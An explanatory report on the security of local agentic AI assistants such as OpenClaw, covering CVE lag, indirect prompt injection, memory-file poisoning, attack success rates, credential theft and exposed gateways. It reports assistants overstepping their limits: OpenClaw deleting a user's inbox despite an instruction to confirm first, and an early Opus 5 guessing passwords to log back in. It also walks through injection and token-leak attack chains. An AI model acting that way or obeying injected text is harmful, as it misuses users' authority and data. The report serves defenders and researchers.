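# Security of AI assistants that hold credentials and act on a user's machine, and why CVE records lag behind their flaws

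## What these assistants are and what a CVE number is for

An agentic assistant is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf. Some run on a company's servers, and others on the user's own computer, where they can open files, run commands, and use the passwords and access tokens stored there. An access token is a string of characters that proves to an online service who is calling. The most prominent local assistant is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work in much the same way.

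Like all software, these programs have security flaws. People who must fix or avoid flaws rely on a public numbering scheme, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw one number that vendors, scanning tools and news reports can all use. Flaws in AI assistants have often received their numbers late or not at all, partly because of how the assistants work and partly because of how the scheme works.

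### One request, step by step

Suppose a user on a train sends a Telegram message to OpenClaw, running on a laptop at home, and asks it to find last month's electricity bill and report the amount due. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides the program into seven components, and even this small request involves all of them.

The message first reaches a channel, the adapter that links OpenClaw to one chat service. The Telegram adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to and passes it on. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, each adapter also converts its input to a common format, turning voice notes into text before the model receives them.

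The gateway is the local server that authenticates connections and passes messages between chat channels, the model and the machine. *Gateway architecture*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, describes it as a single long-running process that by default listens on an address only programs on the same computer can reach. After pairing, phones and other computers can join as "nodes" and give the assistant access to their camera, screen recording or location. The gateway releases messages within a conversation one at a time because two simultaneous runs could overwrite each other's results.

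The agent runtime, which runs the model in a loop, then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for this step. A language model retains nothing between calls, so each time the runtime must supply OpenClaw's standing instructions, some settings files, the earlier conversation and whatever the memory component has stored. It also adds material from skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Accounts differ on how much of a skill is included. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the instruction files themselves as part of the context from the start of a session, whereas freeCodeCamp describes a compact list of names, descriptions and file paths. With such a list, the model can presumably request the full file when a task needs it.

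The runtime sends all this to a model, which may be hosted by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI or run on the user's own hardware. "Local" therefore describes where the assistant's actions happen. If the model is hosted, any file contents that enter the context are still sent to the provider.

The model returns text. Sometimes this is just a reply, but here it contains a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding program to run a command, read a file, open a page or send a message. The model cannot access the disk itself and can only produce the request. The runtime handles simple jobs such as reading a file, while commands for the host machine go back through the gateway to the local execution component, a privileged process. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, this process compares each command with a list of permitted ones, checks whether the user has approved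 it, and then executes it. The command may run in a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network addresses it can reach. Otherwise it runs directly on the host, with full access to files and processes.

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, commands run on the host without an approval prompt under the default settings for a single trusted user. The maintainers regard this as a deliberate choice for convenience and do not consider it a vulnerability by itself.

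The runtime adds the result of the command, here a list of files, to the context and calls the model again. A second tool call opens the bill. In the third round, the context contains the amount due, the model writes a sentence, and the gateway sends it to Telegram. The runtime saves the exchange so that later requests can draw on it. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle, from intake to saved history, with no fixed number of rounds and a default time limit of 48 hours per run.

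### Why the combination is unusual

By the third round, the context held the user's request and the text of a bill that someone else wrote. The model received both as one stream of words.

Suwansathit and colleagues point out that in a traditional application the code determines behaviour, and an attacker who cannot change the code has to look for mistakes in how it handles input. In OpenClaw the model's output steers the program, so anyone who can get text into the model's context has some chance of influencing which command runs next. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction.

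An agentic assistant combines three properties familiar from other software. It has the user's full authority, as a command shell does, but a shell runs what the user types. It is exposed to content from strangers, as a web browser is, but a browser's code limits what a page may do. Its actions are chosen by a component whose decisions no code fixes in advance. A spam filter also makes decisions that no programmer wrote out, but the worst it can do is misfile an email.

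An assistant can expose credentials without any attacker. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reconstruct one case from an anonymous Reddit report, with dummy values in place of real secrets. A user asks OpenClaw to debug a project, the assistant searches the likely configuration files, one of them contains access keys, and the keys end up in the context and possibly in the reply. Each step is a reasonable part of debugging. From 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues that they judged relevant, they conclude that failures often emerge from the way input, model, tools and memory combine. They did not independently confirm that the reported concerns were exploitable, so the reports are better evidence of the kinds of failure people run into than of how often they occur.

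OpenClaw's maintainers similarly say in their trust model that everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares its authority, and that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They advise deciding first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and assuming throughout that an outsider can manipulate the model.

### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

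Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, date the program's release as Clawdbot to 24 November 2025, when it ran only on macOS and took instructions through WhatsApp. The name was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic raised trademark concerns. The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 29 January. Announcing the final name on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger wrote that the community had chosen "Moltbot" in a 5 a.m. Discord discussion, and that he had run trademark searches before adopting "OpenClaw".

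By then the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where its developers publish the code. It passed React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, on 3 March with 250,829 stars, and Li and colleagues put the count above 360,000 by late April. In a post on GitHub's own blog, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Cochran (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure attention, and the number of working installations could be far smaller.

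The organisation behind the code grew more slowly. Steinberger was the sole maintainer until January. Li and colleagues found that when he opened the project to outside contributors, it had no security response team and did not require review of the code in skills submitted to ClawHub, its public marketplace. He joined OpenAI in February, and the project announced a foundation to look after OpenClaw. The program therefore drew security researchers' attention when it had few people to receive their reports.

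### Other assistants and how many people use them

Coding assistants are the older and larger family. They run in a terminal (the window for typed commands) or inside a code editor, where they read a project's files, change them and run the tests. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Many can also connect to MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an assistant through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Desktop assistants such as Anthropic's Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work work the same way on reports and spreadsheets. Browser assistants act on web pages, often ones where the user is already logged in.

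The boundaries between these products keep changing. In July 2026 OpenAI folded Codex into its ChatGPT desktop application and began to retire its Atlas browser. In September Anthropic put Claude's chat and Cowork on one screen, and OpenAI has since announced plans to bring Work into ordinary chat while keeping Codex separate, as reported in Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. People may soon have an agentic assistant on their desktop without choosing to install one.

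By OpenAI's own counts, use has grown quickly. Codex went from under one million weekly users in February 2026 to five million in early June, according to *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* by the Wallstreetcn journalist 董. By mid-July, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had eight million. At the end of September they had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's report on OpenAI's developer day, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3 per cent of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week.

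The series adds a second product partway through, covers only one company, and does not separate work on a user's own computer from work on OpenAI's servers. Still, growth on this scale is hard to explain by a change of definition alone. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a study by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, found that active users of Codex alone grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. It also found that 26.6 per cent of users used skills, and over 10 per cent ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

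In June, knowledge workers outside software development made up about 20 per cent of Codex users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Few of them seem likely to read security notices on GitHub.

OpenAI's "dots" are always-on, hosted personal agents that each use a remote computer for web tasks and, with permission, can sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI can repair a flaw in that remote computer for everyone at once. A repair to a local program protects only the machines that receive the update, so somebody has to learn that an update is necessary.

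### Vulnerabilities, advisories and numbers

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program's security rules should prevent. Once the developers have a fix, they normally publish an advisory, which is a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Every advisory that developers publish through GitHub gets an identifier beginning with GHSA, for GitHub Security Advisory, and people also call the advisory itself "a GHSA".

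A CVE ID identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability and stays the same wherever that vulnerability is discussed. In CVE-2026-24763, for example, 2026 is the year and 24763 is a serial number. Its CVE record describes the flaw and lists the affected product and versions. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign an ID. CNAs are organisations, many of them software vendors, that the CVE Program has authorised to assign IDs to flaws within a stated scope. An advisory can therefore be public for weeks while the flaw it describes has no CVE ID.

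The US National Institute of Standards and Technology builds the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) from CVE records. Its staff add a severity score, a weakness class and a machine-readable product name to records, a process called enrichment. Much patching software depends on these additions.

A CVE number stays the same when a product's name changes, so people can still use it to look up a flaw. Akhond and colleagues list the product affected by CVE-2026-24763 as "OpenClaw/Clawdbot". They describe the flaw as a command-injection weakness, meaning that an attacker's text can become part of a command the program runs. It affects how the program uses Docker, a common tool for running software in isolated containers. Someone who installed the program in December 2025 knew it as Clawdbot, but a warning from the following spring would call it OpenClaw, and a search for the old name might find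 nothing.

A missing CVE number mainly affects people who manage other people's machines. A home user whose assistant updates itself may receive the fix without ever seeing a CVE number. An administrator with several hundred laptops cannot read the notices of every project whose software an employee might have installed, and instead runs a scanner that compares the programs and versions on each machine with published vulnerability data, then sorts the matches by severity. If the scanner works from CVE records, an advisory without one produces no match, however clearly it is written. Scanners that read GitHub's advisories directly miss fewer of these flaws.

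Missing CVE IDs also make flaws hard to count. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed more than 100 OpenClaw advisories and more than 10 published CVEs by April 2026, while Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories up to the middle of that month. Li and colleagues note that such totals can differ greatly depending on how entries are grouped. If every entry had a CVE ID, anyone could compare the lists to see which flaws appeared in both.

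## How text the assistant reads turns into actions with the user's authority

The electricity bill that OpenClaw opened for the user on the train contained only an amount and a due date. Suppose it had also contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any program reading the file to collect the user's other financial documents and send them to some address. The user would not see it, but the model would receive it with the rest of the bill and might act on it.

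In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the assistant will read it and never contacts the assistant. Email is the obvious way to do this because anyone can send one, but a web page, a line in a server log or the name of a chat channel also works if an outsider can write it. Skills can contain such text too.

### From a sentence to a tool call

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) divides the assistant's context into four parts: the standing rules, the user's request, the assistant's own earlier messages and tool calls, and everything from outside. The runtime joins these into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from it. If that output is a tool call, a gate in the surrounding program allows it, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it.

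Labels in the sequence mark the source of each piece of text, and developers train models to give outside text less weight. But u still depends on all of x, including sentences written by strangers.

The gate then detects nothing unusual, because an injected request to send an email has the same form as a genuine one and the user has permitted the assistant to send email. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the runtime "has no basis to distinguish" such a call from what the operator intended. They call this stage of an attack context manipulation and found no counterpart for it in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intrusion techniques. People disagree about whether an injection by itself merits a CVE ID, since there may be no faulty line of code to repair.

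### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security researchers called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that translates source code) has permission to write to a protected billing file that its users cannot change. A user names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

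A programmer can fix that compiler by making it check whether the user may write to the named file. An assistant would have to make the same kind of check on the instructions it reads, but their text doesn't reliably show who is giving them.

An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text from outside, and can send data out, such as by email or a web request. Security writers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because removing any one of the three stops the theft. An assistant that reads strangers' email and the user's files but cannot send anything cannot leak the files, though it may still write a false summary and can still delete the files.

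An ordinary request can combine private data, untrusted text and the ability to send messages. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks OpenClaw to summarize recent Slack conversations. The conversations are private, any participant may have written an instruction into them, and OpenClaw can post messages.

### An email that leads to a file being sent out

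The same thing can happen with a mailbox. Several checks could interrupt the attack, some of which have to detect much more than others.

1. An attacker sends the user an email that looks like a note from an accountant. It contains a checklist, and the last item asks for the latest tax return to go to an outside address. A spam filter might catch it, but the message has no suspicious link or attachment.
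2. The user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the runtime puts the message into the context. A filter that searches incoming text for instructions could flag it here, if it recognises the wording.
3. The model emits a tool call that opens the tax return. A rule confining mail tasks to the mailbox would refuse.
4. The model emits a second tool call, an email with the tax return attached. **This is the best place to stop the attack.** The program can compare the recipient with the addresses the user has approved and ask before sending. It does not have to recognise an injection, only that a file is about to go to a stranger.
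5. The model writes an ordinary summary of the morning's mail. Only a log of tool calls now shows what happened.

Zhao and colleagues tested a gate on tool calls combined with an input filter. The combination stopped every attack, but they tried it with only one model.

Few users will find the evidence left by the fifth step. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider tool logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In one of their scenarios, which involves no theft, a fake marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary of urgent emails, so the user misses the deadline.

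### How memory keeps an injection alive

OpenClaw keeps files that the runtime loads into later sessions, including USER.md, which holds facts about the owner, and AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions. If an injection in an email leads the model to write the attacker's text into one of these files, later sessions load that text as part of the assistant's own notes. The attacker then doesn't need the assistant to read the email again, and deleting the email doesn't remove the text from the file.

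*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) splits this attack into two phases. In the first, the model accepts the injection and changes the file, which the researchers confirm by comparing the workspace before and after. In the second, it carries out the harmful action. In one scenario, USER.md lists an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, so a later backup would send credentials there. For some kinds of file, the researchers planted the text themselves to measure the second phase separately. Those figures apply only after a successful first phase and don't measure how often the first phase succeeds.

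*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that, across that evaluation as a whole, poisoning any one of three things (the assistant's skills, its identity files or its stored knowledge) raised attack success from 24.6 per cent to between 64 and 74 per cent. It also cites a separate study in which multi-step attacks that left a backdoor in the workspace succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time, even against models that resisted single-message injections well. The defences in that study did not track where text in sensitive files had come from.

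*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested AGENTS.md as a carrier for an attacker's instructions in 30 cases. In every OpenClaw configuration, the assistant later carried out the attacker's action in more than half of the cases. This may be because models learn to follow instruction files, and nothing in the file distinguishes a line written by a stranger.

### How often the attacks succeed

Published attack success rates run from a fraction of 1 per cent to 100 per cent, so it matters what each test counted. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a rented server with real but controlled email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts, and tried 169 fixed attacks against each of five models. The attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (10.7 per cent) and most often against Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6 per cent).

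All 15 group-chat attacks in those totals worked against all five models, even when the sender had never paired with the assistant and could not message it privately. OpenClaw labelled group messages as "user" when it passed them to the model, but labelled emails and files as tool results. Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them group-chat messages. In the other 154 cases it failed about 2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Choosing a better model helped a great deal with email and files but did not help with group messages, which the program had labelled wrongly.

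*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports far higher attack success rates on a set of tasks that includes legal filings and privileged correspondence. With OpenClaw, indirect attacks succeeded 65.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2, 59.1 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 12.5 per cent against Opus 4.6. In a developer toolkit from each model's own maker, the rates were 66.2, 58.1 and 9.5 per cent, so here the model mattered much more than the program around it. Changing the recipient of a privileged email was among the most effective attacks, succeeding up to 88.2 per cent of the time. The rate for the open model OSS-120B was only 30.9 per cent because it could not handle enough context and missed some of the injected text.

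*AutoRedClaw* tests coding assistants with 30 ordinary injections that work within one session. Seven (23.3 per cent) succeeded against Codex and five (16.7 per cent) against Claude Code. The difference is too small to rank the two, and Claude Code's lower figure came with a substantial loss of completed work.

A fixed list of attacks measures resistance to tricks already written down. Real attackers can change their wording after a failure, as the 464 participants did in a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They could see the conversation, knew which tool call they had to produce, and could revise as often as they liked. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

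People who could adapt their attacks scored lower than a fixed list, but the competition counted every discarded draft as an attempt, and an attack succeeded only if the assistant's final reply also hid it. More worryingly, successes rose in a nearly straight line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a coding test in which Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, and at least one worked in 13 of the scenarios. Against the older Opus 4.8 without thinking, 17.44 per cent succeeded, and at least one worked in 38 scenarios. Shade had learned its attacks on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might do better.

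### What a small rate becomes over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the published figures allow a rough check. In the table, the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from Anthropic's card. The fourth column shows the formula's result for the values in the second and third columns.

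| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding with Shade | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

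The formula's estimate was too high every time. An average rate of 0.56 per cent may come from a few scenarios where attacks succeed easily and many where they never do, so extra attempts mostly repeat earlier successes or failures. Attackers also reuse techniques, which makes further attempts less likely to add new successes. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, so it is not a strict upper limit.

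Repeated attempts still greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. In the coding scenarios, roughly one attempt in 180 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 tries could succeed in a third of the scenarios. Success rates were higher against Opus 4.6 operating a graphical desktop. VentureBeat reports 17.8 per cent after one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards switched on.

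An attacker who sends the same message to many people can hijack many assistants even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If 100,000 assistants each read the message once and the chance of success is 0.2 per cent, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 200, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Benchmark rates may not carry over to real mailboxes.

### Why training gives no guarantee, and what developers reply

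Developers expose a model to injected text during training and reward it for continuing the user's task. This makes a bad tool call less likely but not impossible, because the trained model still computes its output from the whole sequence, including any injected text, and an attacker can look for wording unlike the training examples.

Training a model on more examples can even leave it more vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen as weak spots. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 tasks against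 the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other copy.

The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. They attribute this to the attack tools rewording a few successful tricks, so the larger collection held more copies and little that was new. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, and it cut the average success rate of off-the-shelf attacks to below half a percent. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still broke up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak spots.

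Other defences have fared worse against attackers who adapt to them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites a joint evaluation by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which attacks beat most of 12 recently proposed defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

Good scores can also become outdated quickly. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. By July, Shade was succeeding in 38 of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. The scenarios or the attack tool may have changed in between. If so, the two results are a poor comparison of the models, and the February result applied only to that particular test.

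Anthropic replies that these tests are designed to favor the attacker, because real attackers usually do not know the target's set-up and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. This is a fair point about a single, monitored target, but it is weaker when an attacker can practice on a private copy of OpenClaw, whose code is public, and then send one message.

The company also replies that its products no longer depend on the model alone to stop attacks. In the Cowork desktop assistant, one layer inspects incoming text and another can block dangerous tool calls. In tests of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, 3.70 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without these layers and none succeeded with both switched on. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

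The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about the result, but mentions OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The improvement looks real, but zero failures in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent in similar scenarios. Someone who connects OpenClaw to Opus 5 also gets the model but presumably not Cowork's two layers.

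### Damage without an attacker

An assistant can also misuse the user's authority when nobody has tricked it. In February 2026, a director of AI alignment at Meta reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her inbox, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She said the inbox was so large that the program condensed its context to make room and lost her instruction.

This is one person's report, but it fits how these programs work. The instruction "Ask me first" was a sentence in the assistant's context, and no code enforced it.

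Zheng and colleagues describe a similar failure in which the model still has the user's instruction but misreads it. A user asks OpenClaw to organise and archive old email, and the model classifies many messages as expired and deletes them without asking. People rarely spell out everything they mean by such requests. Zheng and colleagues also cite an audit of the program, then called Clawdbot, in which 58.9 per cent of runs were safe overall, but none were safe when the user's intention was ambiguous.

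A model can also overstep its bounds when its task is clear. Anthropic reports that an early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The company saw such behaviour very rarely. A filter that looks for injected text can't catch this kind of mistake, because no text was injected. A gate that requires approval before a bulk deletion or a new login would work whether or not text was injected, because the runtime applies it regardless of what the model's context contains.

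## Where the credentials are kept and how they are stolen

An assistant usually logs in with credentials its owner has already given it. To answer the message from the train, OpenClaw needed a key for the model provider and a token for its Telegram bot. If it also reads the owner's email, it probably holds an OAuth grant, which lets a program act in an account without knowing the password. Other credentials, such as the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers, were already on the laptop when the owner installed the assistant.

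| Credential | Where it usually sits | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | OpenClaw's configuration or environment files | Use the model at the owner's expense |
| Chat-bot token | The same files, sometimes also debug logs | Read and send messages as the bot |
| OAuth grant | OpenClaw's credentials folder | Act in the connected account until someone revokes the grant |
| Gateway token | OpenClaw's configuration, and the browser that opens its control panel | Control the assistant |
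| SSH key | A folder in the user's home directory | Log in to the user's servers |
| Browser session | The browser's profile folder | Act as the user on sites where the user is logged in |
| Secret in an environment variable | The memory of a running program | Whatever that secret permits |
| Secret mentioned in conversation | Memory files and saved history | Whatever that secret permits |

Li and colleagues found that OpenClaw, as of March 2026, stored keys and tokens in plain text, protected only by file permissions. It did not use the operating system's keychain, an encrypted store that releases a secret to a program on request and can ask the user first. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* lists browser profiles and password-manager databases among the other files that someone who controls OpenClaw could reach. A password manager normally encrypts its database, so a thief who copies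 it still needs the master password.

Memory files are easy to overlook. If an owner once told the assistant a bank password, the file may contain it in plain text, and moving the API keys to a keychain would not remove it.

### What a command inherits

When one program starts another, the new program by default runs under the same user account and gets a copy of the first program's environment variables, which are a set of named values. Developers often put API keys in these variables to keep the keys out of their source code.

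File permissions on an ordinary computer separate one user from another, but do much less to separate programs run by the same user. OpenClaw typically runs under the owner's main login, according to Li and colleagues. So if the assistant runs a project's tests directly on the host, the test program and any program it starts can read the owner's SSH keys, although no test needs them.

The assistant could reduce the risk by removing secrets from the environment before it starts a command, but the command can still open the files those secrets came from. A sandbox can block access to both, and short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials are less useful to an attacker if they leak.

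### Files, logs and web addresses

The simplest way to steal credentials is to read the file that stores them. Any malicious program running under the same account can do this, and an injected instruction can make the assistant do it. Li and colleagues cite a skill, disguised as a weather assistant, that stole API keys from an environment file in a folder still named Clawdbot.

SecurityScorecard found that some owners had uploaded configuration files containing API keys and gateway tokens to public GitHub repositories. Deleting such a file leaves the earlier version in the repository's history, so the owner has to revoke the exposed keys and tokens.

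Logs are a less obvious place to find credentials. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in which the Telegram adapter wrote its bot token to the log when logging was set to its most detailed level. People turn on that level when something is broken, and they are then likely to paste the log into a public bug report or ask an assistant to read it.

Cruz points out in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that OpenClaw's control panel can also take the gateway token in its web address. Browsers save addresses in their history, and many servers log them. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* reports that many control panels on the internet used unencrypted HTTP, which lets anyone on the network path read the token.

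### A gateway that strangers can reach

Sources disagree about where OpenClaw's gateway listens by default. SecurityScorecard writes that it listens on all network interfaces, including the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and OpenClaw's documentation both describe a program that listens only on the machine it runs on. The second account seems right for an ordinary installation, but it does not explain how so many gateways became public.

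Cruz, a researcher at the security-rating firm Bitsight, followed the steps an impatient owner might take. The owner rents a cheap server to reach the assistant from anywhere and, during set-up, chooses to have it listen on every network interface. The browser then won't identify the device because the page is not encrypted. The error message recommends a private network, but it also mentions a setting that turns off the device check, leaving only the token to control access.

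Some owners instead put a reverse proxy, a small server that forwards outside requests, on the same machine as the gateway. Every visitor then appears to be a local user, which can leave the gateway with no authentication. Even when OpenClaw required a token, it set no minimum strength, and Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Versions released before the final name change could run without authentication if the owner chose.

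An open control panel can expose the assistant's credentials as well as give away control of it. Zheng and colleagues cite an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of administrative interfaces leaking complete configuration files containing API keys, bot tokens and OAuth secrets.

### A client that sends its token to the attacker

A gateway that listens only on its own machine can still lose its token if a client sends the token to another machine. Its clients include the control panel in the browser and the tools that the model calls. Each one connects to the gateway's address over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, and presents the token to prove that it may connect. OpenClaw let a caller replace the usual address through a parameter called gatewayUrl, which is useful when the gateway runs on another computer.

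Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed what went wrong from the patches:

1. **What the code accepted.** The tool code trimmed stray spaces from the address and then used it, whatever it was. The code for outgoing messages passed along an address in the same way. A tool call could therefore name a server that belonged to an attacker, and an injected email could lead the model to make that call.
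2. **When the token left.** The client sent the token while setting up the connection. The attacker's server only had to receive the attempt.
3. **What the token allowed.** An attacker who could reach the real gateway could now connect to it as an authorised operator. The gateway also let an operator rewrite the list of approved commands through the channel it used to send work to the host. The attacker could add a program to the list, and the assistant's next command could run it with full access to the machine.

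The model never handles the token in this attack. The client adds it after the model produces its output, so a filter that searches that output for secrets would find only a web address.

Three changes closed the path. The code for outgoing messages now ignores a supplied address and uses the configured one. The tool code accepts only local addresses on the gateway's own port and any remote gateway the owner has configured, and it refuses all others before connecting. The third change removed the approval list from the commands an operator can send through that channel.

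Each of the three advisories was rated moderate or high, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that together they formed a complete path from a tool call to running code on the host. If the gateway listens only locally, however, an outsider can't use a stolen token without some other way to reach the gateway. The reconstruction also shows only what the old code permitted, and isn't evidence that anyone used the path. Rewriting the assistant's own settings does seem to be a common step in attacks on OpenClaw, since MITRE (2026) lists it with prompt injection among the frequent techniques in its investigations.

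The related one-click takeover, CVE-2026-25253, did not depend on the model. The control panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it and connected to that address without requiring confirmation. If a user clicked a crafted link, the browser sent the gateway token to the attacker's server. According to SecurityScorecard, the attack worked even when the gateway listened only locally, because the victim's browser runs on the same machine as the gateway. Li and colleagues explain that browsers do not stop a web page from opening a WebSocket to a local program, so the attacker's page could connect to the gateway.

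The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January 2026, and the flaw's GitHub advisory is GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq. The CVE ID was in public use within five days of the fix, by 3 February, when the threat-hunting company Hunt.io published *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) in response to it.

People have described CVE-2026-25253 inconsistently, even though the flaw has a number. Li and colleagues attach the number to an attack called ClawJacked, in which a malicious page guesses the secret for the local gateway because OpenClaw did not limit repeated attempts from the same machine. In other descriptions, the attacker is sent the secret. These failures need different repairs and are probably two separate flaws.

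The same kind of mistake recurred in March, in the set-up program that connects OpenClaw to a remote gateway. The program could discover a gateway on the network and save its address without asking the owner to confirm it. An attacker on the same network could pose as the gateway and collect the credentials. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.3 and lists version 2026.3.28 as the fix. As of 12 May, the entry had no CVE ID.

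### How many gateways were exposed

Published counts range from 88 to almost half a million. Li and colleagues report more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, more than 30,000 with "material security risks" and more than 15,000 that are "directly exploitable". These figures come from three different scans, which VentureBeat had listed together in a table in March, although they look like one population and two subsets of it.

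The largest number comes from Etay Maor of the network-security company Cato Networks, who searched Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, live during an interview on 24 March. The 30,000 figure is Cruz's total of distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February. He counted every exposed instance he found, so others added the phrase "material security risks" when they repeated his figure. The 15,000 figure comes from SecurityScorecard, which in February had found about 42,900 addresses and flagged 15,200 instances as vulnerable.

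Other scans offer a comparison with these figures. Modat, which also scans the internet, started from 1,487 machines that announced themselves through a protocol meant for local networks, and could open the control panel on 88 of them. SiliconANGLE (2026) preserves the figures from SecurityScorecard's first edition, and longform.social gives a Censys count made a week after Maor's search.

| Scan date, 2026 | Source | What was counted | Result |
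|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Modat | Self-announcing machines with a reachable control panel | 88 |
| 31 January | Censys | Pages titled with either of the two older names | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct instances on the default port, added up over daily scans | over 30,000 |
| Reported 9 February | SiliconANGLE | IP addresses with a control panel (SecurityScorecard, first edition) | 28,663 |
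| February, later edition | SecurityScorecard | IP addresses with a control panel | about 42,900 |
| 24 March | VentureBeat | Maor's live Censys search | almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | longform.social | Censys, by the way the application responds | 63,070 |

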